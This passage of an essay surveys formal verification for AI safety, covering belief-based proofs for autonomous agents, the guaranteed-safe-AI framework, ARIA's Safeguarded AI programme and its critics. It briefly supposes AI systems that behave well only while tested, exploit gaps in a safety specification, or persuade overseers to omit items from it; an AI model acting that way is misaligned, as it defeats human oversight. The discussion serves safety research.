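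They can also recover guarantees about results by adding assumptions. Dennis and colleagues proved that the rescue robot, searching a grid of nine squares, will find the survivor if its sensors and motors work perfectly and the survivor stays still. The proof fails without the assumption that the survivor stays still. So the guarantee again depends on a model of the world, but one written as short statements that anyone can read and question.

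Software can monitor some of these assumptions while the machine runs. For a version of the cruise control, Dennis assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions shortened one check from 32 minutes to 8. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected the broken assumption and issued a warning. Designers still have to decide what the car should do after a warning.

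A harder case arises when every option looks dangerous. Fisher and colleagues' general rule, where I means "the agent intends", is

B ( g → ◇ bad ) → ¬I g

The rule is that an agent never intends a goal if it believes achieving that goal will eventually lead to something bad. An aircraft can't obey this rule by doing nothing if doing nothing is also dangerous. The researchers hope to add probabilities and degrees of seriousness, so that an agent never picks an option it believes is more likely than the others to end badly. That would require a limited ranking of accidents, as in the ACAS X states where no advice is provably safe.

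### Who decides what "unsafe" means

People have to define "bad", because the logic does not. Webster and colleagues needed a minimum distance between aircraft, but the relevant rule only forbids flying so close "as to create a danger of collision", so they borrowed 500 feet from a rule about low flying. An aircraft 200 feet directly above another is too close by this definition, but acceptable in the ACAS X proofs, which required only 100 feet of vertical separation.

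Engineers also cannot simply translate the Rules of the Air into logic. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the rules are about 15,000 words long, several passages are ambiguous, and formalising all of them would be impractical. Webster and colleagues add that breaking a rule is sometimes the safest course. Still, choosing these definitions is the same sort of work as listing hazards for a train.

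The 500-foot limit caused another difficulty because, although a sensor can report "aircraft approaching", Webster and colleagues had to model the flight paths of both aircraft to check a distance. The two passed 1,129 feet apart in their first model but 820 feet apart in a more detailed flight simulator, partly because aircraft in the first model changed direction instantly. Adding a realistic rate of turn reduced the distance to 929 feet. The property was still about a belief, but the agent acquired that belief exactly when the modelled distance fell below 500 feet, so the result depended on the model as much as any proof about outcomes would. Checking beliefs saves engineers from modelling the world only when some other part of the machine supplies the belief.

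### Beliefs inside a neural network

Fisher and colleagues designed their method for agents with explicit reasons, and they note that the reasons of neural networks are often opaque. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks. A proof that a neural network never does what it believes to be harmful would be valuable because it would rule out deliberate harm without anyone having to predict every consequence of the network's actions.

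But it is unclear what B would mean for a language model. In Gwendolen, "B safe" is true if "safe" is in the agent's list of beliefs or follows from it. A language model has no such list. The AI company Anthropic, which researches what happens inside these models, writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally" (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*).

Researchers have made progress on reading at least some of a model's internal states. In October 2025 Anthropic published evidence that language models can introspect on these states. Activation Oracles, a project Anthropic listed that December, trained models to answer questions in plain language about their own activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how his interpretability team has turned to tasks relevant to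 AI safety that researchers can test on today's models.

Even with much better tools, a belief read from a neural network would differ from the B in a proof. A translation of the network's activity can be wrong, whereas the entries in a Gwendolen agent's list are its beliefs. For example, researchers who train a model on documents asserting a false fact have to investigate whether the model then truly believes it. Even a correct translation might identify a belief that has no influence on the choice. A Gwendolen plan's guard rules this out, since the plan can't run without the belief.

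Another obstacle is that a monitor on a language model checks only the inputs that occur, whereas AJPF can try all 16 combinations of the cruise control's inputs. Engineers would need proofs about the network itself to cover inputs that haven't occurred. For now, interpretability can provide something more like Dennis's warning system than a certificate.

A more practical option is to keep the agent small and explicit, with neural networks underneath it. Dennis describes architectures of this kind, in which image classifiers and planners report to the agent. AJPF can then prove that the agent responds correctly to the reports. How useful this is depends on how much of the real decision the agent still makes. In Webster and colleagues' aircraft, the planner already gives each route figures for time, fuel and safety, and the agent relies on them. Suppose a neural network replaced that planner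 and reported a good safety figure for a route, even though its internal activity showed that the route was dangerous. The agent could choose the route without believing that anything was wrong, and its certificate would still be valid.

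## Bounding harm within a model of the world

A certificate about an agent's beliefs doesn't catch a planner's error when it wrongly reports a dangerous route as safe. Catching that error requires comparing the route with a separate description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such descriptions, often with the help of AI. A powerful AI system could then act only after a proof that, within the description, the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. This plan is the most ambitious attempt to apply the engineers' method to advanced AI, because it is meant to cover systems more intelligent than people.

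They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

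### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three parts to the AI itself:

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If the modellers are unsure of the probabilities, it returns a set of possible distributions.
- The safety specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the AI has observed and done so far. The number can be the probability that the policy causes a specified harm.
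- The verifier calculates this number, or proves a limit on it, in a form that other people can check.

A guarantee then reads:

under world model M, policy π causes the specified harm within n steps with probability at most ε

The lift's certificate had the same form, but in that case a single ride with the door open was enough to violate φ. No single history can violate a limit on a probability, because an accident can happen even when its chance is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore use "safety" in a broader sense than Alpern and Schneider do.

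### A bound for a small power grid

Suppose an AI controls a small power grid and makes one decision every hour. The grid can be normal, strained or blacked out, and blackout is the forbidden state. Under the AI's policy π, the world model gives these probabilities for the next hour:

| From | To normal | To strained | To blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

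The specification says that a grid that starts out normal must have a chance of at most 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, of blacking out within three hours. The verifier works backwards from the end:

1. With one hour left, a strained grid blacks out with probability 0.01. A normal grid cannot black out.
2. With two hours left, a normal grid has to become strained first and then fail, which has probability 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. A strained grid can fail at once, or stay strained and fail in the next hour, which gives 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0109.
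3. With three hours left, a normal grid either stays normal or becomes strained, so its risk is 0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.0109 = 0.000414.

This is about 1 in 2,400, so the verifier accepts the policy.

But the grid has rarely been strained, and the engineers can only say that the 0.01 in the table lies somewhere between 0.005 and 0.02. Call this probability q, and let the chance of staying strained be 0.10 − q so that the row still adds up to one. The same three steps then give

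risk = 0.0416q − 0.02q²

which ranges from 0.00021 to 0.00082. The verifier has to use the highest value, so it now rejects the policy, although nothing about the policy or the grid has changed. To get it accepted, the engineers would have to show that q is no more than about 0.012.

They could also certify a shorter period. Over two hours the highest risk is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which is within the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short certificates like this, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. Each proof is easier, but the risks add up. Twelve two-hour certificates in a day allow a total risk of nearly 0.5%, so a limit is of little use unless it specifies the period it applies to.

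The model might also be wrong in some way that no range of probabilities covers. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model fails with probability at most δ at each step, a policy certain to meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ over n steps. With δ = 0.001, the model's failures could add 0.3% to the grid's risk over three hours, about seven times the risk calculated inside the model. Over a year of hourly decisions, the guaranteed probability falls almost to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want software that monitors the model for signs of inaccuracy and switches to a backup controller when it finds them.

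### Levels of ambition

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
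| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures from inputs and responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using internal states too |
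| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Sampling with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. In the middle column, which ranks specifications, level 7 is the full account of human goals that nobody has. The train's formula and the grid's limit on blackouts belong at level 3, and the proposal depends on useful specifications existing between levels 3 and 7.

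A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. A perfect proof about a level 1 simulator would inherit every error in the simulator. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that today's learned models predict well but typically leave out the operating assumptions, causes and limits that a safety argument depends on. For instance, a model might learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to show how the danger changes when visibility gets worse during a drive.

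People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They would instead let the people in the model do anything within a stated set of behaviours, and require the proof to hold for every behaviour in that set. This method worked for lift passengers pressing buttons. But if a power grid's customers may all switch on their ovens at once, the proof can't give a useful bound on harm unless the modellers exclude that case, which requires an assumption about how people behave.

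Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of the proposal reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This makes it plausible that much of the world is predictable, but a safety guarantee requires more. Someone planning a burglary has to predict only what happens along one route into the building, while someone guaranteeing that nobody will get in has to consider every route. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form no auditor can read. Sceptics such as Hatfield-Dodds think the modelling problem is much harder than the proposal allows.

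### A cap on harm relative to doing nothing

A blackout is easy to recognise, but many AI systems could hurt people in ways that nobody has listed. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, offers a more general form of specification. Slightly rewritten, it is:

P( ∃ v : Harmed(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ) < 1/10,000

Here v is a person, and ω determines everything the model leaves to chance, such as storms and equipment faults. The model runs twice for each ω, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of drawing such an ω must be below 1 in 10,000.

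To check this for the grid, the verifier needs a model of how the same storm would play out with the AI in control and with it doing nothing, as well as the table of probabilities. Suppose that every blackout harms the same patient, who depends on a ventilator at home, and that the probability of a blackout within three hours is 0.001 if the AI does nothing and 0.000414 if it is in control. If the AI's blackouts happen only in storms that would have brought the grid down anyway, the harm it causes by this measure is zero. If they happen only on days when the grid would otherwise have been fine, the measure is 0.000414 and the AI fails, even though it more than halved the patient's risk.

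The formula does not include people the AI saves, so nobody has to decide how many rescues make up for an injury. It also does not distinguish one victim from a million, since both count as "at least one person". Designers could fix this by setting stricter limits for larger accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that societies can already set limits on how often harmful events of various sizes may happen.

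The comparison with doing nothing causes more trouble. If an AI took over a grid from human operators, "doing nothing" could mean that those operators run it or that nobody does. Under the second reading, nearly everyone would come to harm without the AI, so the formula would hardly restrict what the AI may do to them. The same ambiguity affects measures of an AI's side effects that use inaction as their baseline.

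The proposal requires people to formalise a definition of harm, a baseline, a period and a limit. They don't have to rank the outcomes that stay within the limit, so the formal specification omits most of what they want from electricity. Dalrymple also wants the benefits of each deployment to exceed its risks, but leaves that judgement to deliberation among the people affected.

The definition of harm is the largest item on this list. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, Dalrymple and colleagues say a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because many different facts can affect whether advice turns out to be harmful. The obvious alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but it is hard to read beliefs from a neural network. Engineers could use a simpler stand-in for harm, but a system that searches hard for good results may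 find actions that satisfy the stand-in and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be completely satisfied, unlike a score with no upper limit, so that the system has no reason to keep pushing for more. This removes some of the incentive to exploit the specification, but an AI that is also trying to cut the grid's costs would still have a reason to look for gaps in it.

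### A design that arrives with its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, concentrate on who has to be trusted. Both of them later worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, an AI that nobody trusts does most of the work:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI discovers how to do the task, for example by training a neural network.
3. An AI turns the discovery into ordinary program code and writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
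4. A small trusted program checks the proof. Secure hardware runs the code only if the proof is valid.

Their example is the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python and can verify proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. The AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker. This protects people only if the checker has no flaw that a dishonest author can exploit, as the bugs in Lean showed.

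Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, so once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as efficiently. Replacing networks with code would remove one of the largest obstacles to the approach, but AI tools would first have to extract the algorithm from the network. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to write out everything it knows as code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control.

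Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is sufficient. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right for an exactly described machine, because one could in principle check every state. However, a proof can exist but be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Attackers can also exploit things the description leaves out. Some have broken into verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for the hardware too, along with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys.

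Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal requires formalising more of human goals for some devices than for others. For a computer, they suggest proving that nobody can gain access without valid credentials, which involves no human values beyond the wish to keep intruders out. The requirements can grow quickly for DNA synthesis machines. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens and a way of recognising them. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine design software that produces only molecules that are provably safe for humans, which would require a model of human biology. At the top of their scheme are rules about rules, which might encode "basic human values" that every other rule has to respect. Their proposal can be useful without that top layer, but their broader promise of a safe society depends on it.

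The first step on the list is the weakest, because the AI helps people write the specification. The checker can catch an error in the proof but cannot detect whether the AI has persuaded people to leave something out of the specification. An untrusted AI could be useful here if it only pointed out gaps and counterexamples, since people can judge those for themselves.

### ARIA's attempt and its change of course

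Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, the main attempt to put these ideas into practice, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded it. ARIA's programme page lists a budget of £59m. The programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would model an application, check another AI's proposed behaviour against the specification and release it only with a valid proof.

Dalrymple's thesis of 2024 set out to refute three claims:

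- Nobody can write a formal definition of safety for a system that acts in the real world.
- Even if they could, an AI trained to meet the specification provably would not be competitive.
- Even if it were competitive, nobody would use it.

By the end, he wanted a demonstration in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The AI would have to outperform existing operations and cope better when things went wrong.

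The network inside such a system could be too large to verify. Dalrymple suggested that, before each action, a fast verifier could instead check that a simple backup controller would still be able to bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over. The previous check would already have shown that the backup could restore safety from that point, so the system would be safe by the same step-by-step reasoning used for the train.

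He also used a simplified game-theoretic model to study when rival developers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He hoped to show that this approach could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years while yielding more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If so, joining the agreement could be in each developer's interest, provided the others joined too.

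ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part of the programme, which covered AI that helps to write world models, AI that searches for proofs, and a method for training controllers that a verifier can check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited full proposals that June. By the end of November, ARIA had called off the selection, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists this part of the programme as cancelled.

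Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the £18m was supposed to produce would soon appear anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed.

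ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains. The plan had been to show a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems behind it, so it helps less if anyone can get a dangerous model elsewhere.

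Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* redirects the £18m to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22m into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

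None of these reasons shows that the gatekeeper cannot work. But the change of course left the second and third of Dalrymple's claims largely untested for physical systems, since ARIA cancelled both the organisation that would have trained a provably safe controller and the round in which teams would have used one. Cybersecurity is also an easier place to start. Dalrymple pointed out that results come faster in information technology, and a firewall specification needs neither a weather model nor a general definition of harm. Success there would be good evidence that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but much weaker evidence that anyone can bound the harm done by an AI that runs a grid. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature.

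In her thesis, Ammann keeps Dalrymple's form of specification, which sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. In a letter the same year, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) warns that it is still hard to get the specification and the assumptions right for a real system. She acknowledges in the thesis that the acceptable level of risk is a choice, and that the people it affects have to make it. She wants groups with different interests to deliberate over it, and suggests formal bargaining methods for combining their preferences, even when researchers know those preferences only in part.

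How researchers put the question to these groups will matter. A limit of 0.0005 for every three hours allows about three blackouts every two years, because a year has 2,920 such periods. The three-hour figure sounds stricter, so someone might well accept it but refuse the same limit stated as three blackouts every two years. The ventilator patient and the owner of a factory with its own generator are unlikely to agree on either figure.

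## The objection that the world and the network are the obstacle, not the goal

Some sceptics accept that a certificate doesn't need an account of human goals. They agree that the ventilator patient and the factory owner might eventually settle on a limit for blackouts, which engineers could then write as a formula. But they don't expect certificates to cover the AI threats that matter most, such as engineered viruses and mass disinformation, because nobody can describe the biology or the society involved well enough to prove anything about it.

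Andrew Dickson makes this case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which responds to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues.

### A correct program on a failed mission

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while people want to know what will happen in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not cause the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

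Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with around a million users, and considers verification useful alongside other methods. He objects that the world model in guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Replacing one question with another can still be progress. The proof for trains replaces "will this train stop in time?" with "can its brakes always slow it by b?", which engineers can test on a track. The sceptics' argument is strongest where the new question is harder to answer than the old one.

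Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that neural networks are too large to verify, but says the proposal needs proofs only about what a network's proposed actions would do in the world model.

### What a DNA synthesiser would have to prove

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence that the user enters. The most ambitious property for such a machine would be:

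make(s) → s cannot harm anyone

Dickson thinks that even if s is the genome of a virus, a precise prediction would require simulating the virus in a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, which still had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the property would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

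A much weaker property uses a list L of known pathogens:

make(s) → s matches nothing in L

The machine can check this by comparing text, without a model of the body. But it would still make a new virus, and Dickson says experts fear new viruses as more people get access to powerful AI.

Omohundro prefers a list W of permitted sequences:

make(s) → s is in W

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe. A biosafety board could approve sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then be about digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. This would block new viruses unless the board approved one by mistake, but a scientist with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for approval. The proposal is sensible, but the sceptics had some reason to expect a bolder one, since he and Tegmark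 had also imagined design software that releases only molecules proved safe for humans.

Ammann suggests a property between these extremes. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could pair each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus enter. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If the virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of surface protein, that means 50,000 small simulations instead of one simulation of an entire body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts this because the model only has to be sound, meaning that it may overestimate the danger but must never underestimate it.

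This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but it covers just one way DNA can cause harm. Dickson also mentions using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell, in which case the virus's ability to enter cells is irrelevant. The small simulations would also have to be reliable, and Ammann concedes that her wider plan, which adds a library of antibodies against dangerous proteins, is beyond current capabilities.

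### A program that must not break someone else's database

A commenter on Dickson's essay described a similar difficulty that involves no biology. Programmers can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions, and they may eventually be able to prove that it withstands every attack. It would be harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet, because a certain sequence of messages might crash the server even if each message is normal.

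The two kinds of proof differ in what they protect:

- To protect the program: for every environment E, the program behaves correctly when it runs with E.
- To protect the servers: for every server D, D behaves correctly when the program runs with it.

A proof that the program is protected can allow for any behavior by the environment, just as the lift's proof allowed for passengers pressing any buttons. This doesn't work for protecting the servers, because any behavior includes, for example, crashing on receipt of the word "hello", so only a program that sends nothing would pass. To rule out such servers, the programmers need the code of every server their program might reach, and they have to find the bugs that the servers' own developers missed.

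The commenter concluded that DNA poses the same kind of problem but a far worse one, because people can at least copy software's behavior and rerun it exactly.

Developers can avoid this difficulty for databases by proving that the server behaves correctly whatever any program sends it. They then don't need to restrict the other program, which returns the problem to its easier form. Biologists can't do the same for people, because nobody can redesign the human body to withstand every virus. For DNA, most of the protection has to come from controlling what the machines make.

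### Omohundro's case for designing around the proof

Protecting the server is close to Omohundro's main aim, which he told critics is to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, whether or not anyone can prove the AI itself safe. As in his scheme with Tegmark, a power station or a chip factory would act on an AI's request only if it came with a valid proof.

He also thinks critics judge verification by systems that nobody designed to be verified. Turing's result about the halting problem applies to programs in general, but engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. For example, if a search might take an unpredictable amount of time, they can add a time limit and a safe fallback so that the system's safety doesn't depend on how long the search would take.

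Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete formal rules. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has tested models built on top of them. Other commenters objected that nobody can calculate from those laws how water freezes, let alone what a brain will do. Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. A weight on a spring obeys

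m x″ = −kx

so its energy, E = mv²/2 + kx²/2, never changes. The term mv²/2 can't be negative, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With k = 100 newtons per metre and E = 2 joules, that is 20 centimetres, however long it swings. The proof for trains found a similar shortcut. His critics doubt that anything so neat exists for minds or large neural networks, and Omohundro agrees that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail. He would put limits on what they can do instead.

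Omohundro's bridge example raises a more serious problem. People have built millions of bridges that rarely fall down, and he wants their design rules written in Lean so that anyone can check whether a new design follows them. One critic pointed out that the rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand. An AI trying to make a bridge collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and said they must become much stricter. Lean can check that a design follows the stricter rules, but engineers have to find out some other way whether the rules are strict enough.

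Dickson raises a related difficulty about finished machines. A buyer with a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. A user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine running it at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device, but acknowledges that they work only if the hardware is trustworthy.

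### Manheim's self-driving car

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), David Manheim tries to show that a proof could be useful on public roads. He combines three kinds of evidence: proofs that the car's basic software works, measured failure rates for its sensors, and a proof that the car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules in mathematical form. A neural network may do the driving, but a small verified program blocks any action that breaks the rules.

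RSS requires a car to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian who has priority, even if the car accelerates for its full response time before braking. Take a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) that responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². It could cover 5.25 m and reach 11 m/s before braking, then need another 12.1 m to stop. With the 50-centimetre margin, the rule requires nearly 18 m between the car and a pedestrian standing in its path.

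But pedestrians move, and a child running at 3 m/s covers about 8 m in the 2.7 seconds this car takes to stop. The car therefore has to slow down for every child within about 8 m of its path, unless the proof assumes that children stay on the pavement, in which case it doesn't cover a child who runs out. After a critic complained that RSS was nowhere near a formal account of avoiding accidents, Manheim added explicit exceptions for pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing and for other events that the car cannot avoid. He argues that a safe driver is one who doesn't cause accidents, since no driver can guarantee never to be in one. This makes the property provable, but it's a weaker guarantee than many parents would want.

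Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection. The car has to recognise when it sees something unlike its training data, such as a new kind of scooter, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed with the general claim and added "modulo assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion. Dietterich proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions, which is a better test than asking whether a car is "provably safe".

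### The forecasts about AI and proof

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought the harder work of modelling and specification would have to wait for superintelligence, by which time it would be too late. He argued that an AI that matched human experts would just add more experts to problems on which people had already spent millions of hours.

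The forecast about proofs came true and now looks cautious. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic had its model Claude write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years, but several dozen AI agents did it in 11 days, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. Earlier, in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software company Galois was surprised at how well Claude handled proofs, although a person still had to manage the work. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that AI could now make software verification practical on a large scale.

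This undermines Dickson's argument that more experts would make little difference, at least for proofs. His point about modelling has held up better. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and Lean quickly rejects a faulty proof of it. But nobody has a one-line definition of harmless DNA, and finding a fault in a model of the immune system takes laboratory work. Ammann expects AI to help people write such models and find counterexamples to them, but a proof in pure mathematics is weak evidence that it will.

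Omohundro's plan for infrastructure has benefited most because much of it consists of proofs about software, but the size of the software still matters. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* (2026) describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as less risky targets for verification, and recommends looking for other measures to protect larger programs.

### The disagreements that remain

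Some of the dispute came from treating different proposals as one. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, said that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics. Dickson took this to be the general ambition and objected that no real system comes with such a guarantee. Ammann replied that guaranteed safe AI can also mean a proved limit on the probability of harm. Dickson doubts that such a limit would be of much interest unless it were almost zero. He is right about attackers, because they can keep trying. If each attempt to make a pathogen has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is about 95%. But storms don't become more frequent when earlier ones fail to cause a blackout, so a power company can make good use of a limit well above zero.

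Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced by Ammann's reply. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. Ammann is fairly open about this limit, and recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She thinks secure infrastructure would still reduce the damage that a rogue AI could do. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but does not consider it an AI safety agenda. Ammann's argument is convincing for an AI that attacks computers, but much less so for one that manipulates its users.

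They also disagree about whether anyone can build a model that is sound without being so cautious that it forbids everything useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea "risible", and says that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring checks whether the model still fits. But his main doubt is whether such a model can be built, and only working examples can answer that.

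He has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody will produce one such example, a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. He wins if no verified design with at least three working copies exists by the end of 2026. If one does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. The goal is simple, since the lock should open only with its key, but people discussing the bet immediately started arguing about what counts as picking a lock.

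## The objection that no rule short of human values is safe

Some writers on AI think no list of safety rules is enough, because a sufficiently capable system will find whatever the list leaves out. In their view, a list of hazards is enough for engineers designing a train, because the train won't look for ways around it, but an advanced AI might, so it would need a specification that contains everything people care about.

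### A wish in a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome happens. A fire has trapped the owner's mother in a building, and the owner can't go in. The device doesn't accept English, so the owner sets it to favour futures in which the mother is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach it.

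If the owner had added a rule against blowing up the building, the mother could still have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Each rule excludes some bad ways to grant the wish, but there are too many such ways to list, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In a 2024 note, he adds that the essay is about how much information an AI's goal would have to contain, not what the AI could understand. An AI might predict exactly what the owner would have wanted and still pursue the goal it was built with.

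### Values with no short description

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website about AI alignment, develops this into a thesis about algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces something. Three claims support it:

- Human values consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation, and these don't seem to reduce to one another.
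- No simple principle generates these facts. Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure is one of many failures.
- Small errors can be very costly. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes required someone to be conscious.

Arbital contrasts human values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core, a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A system that learns this preference from some questions can apply it to very different ones. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in familiar moral cases may fail in a new one.

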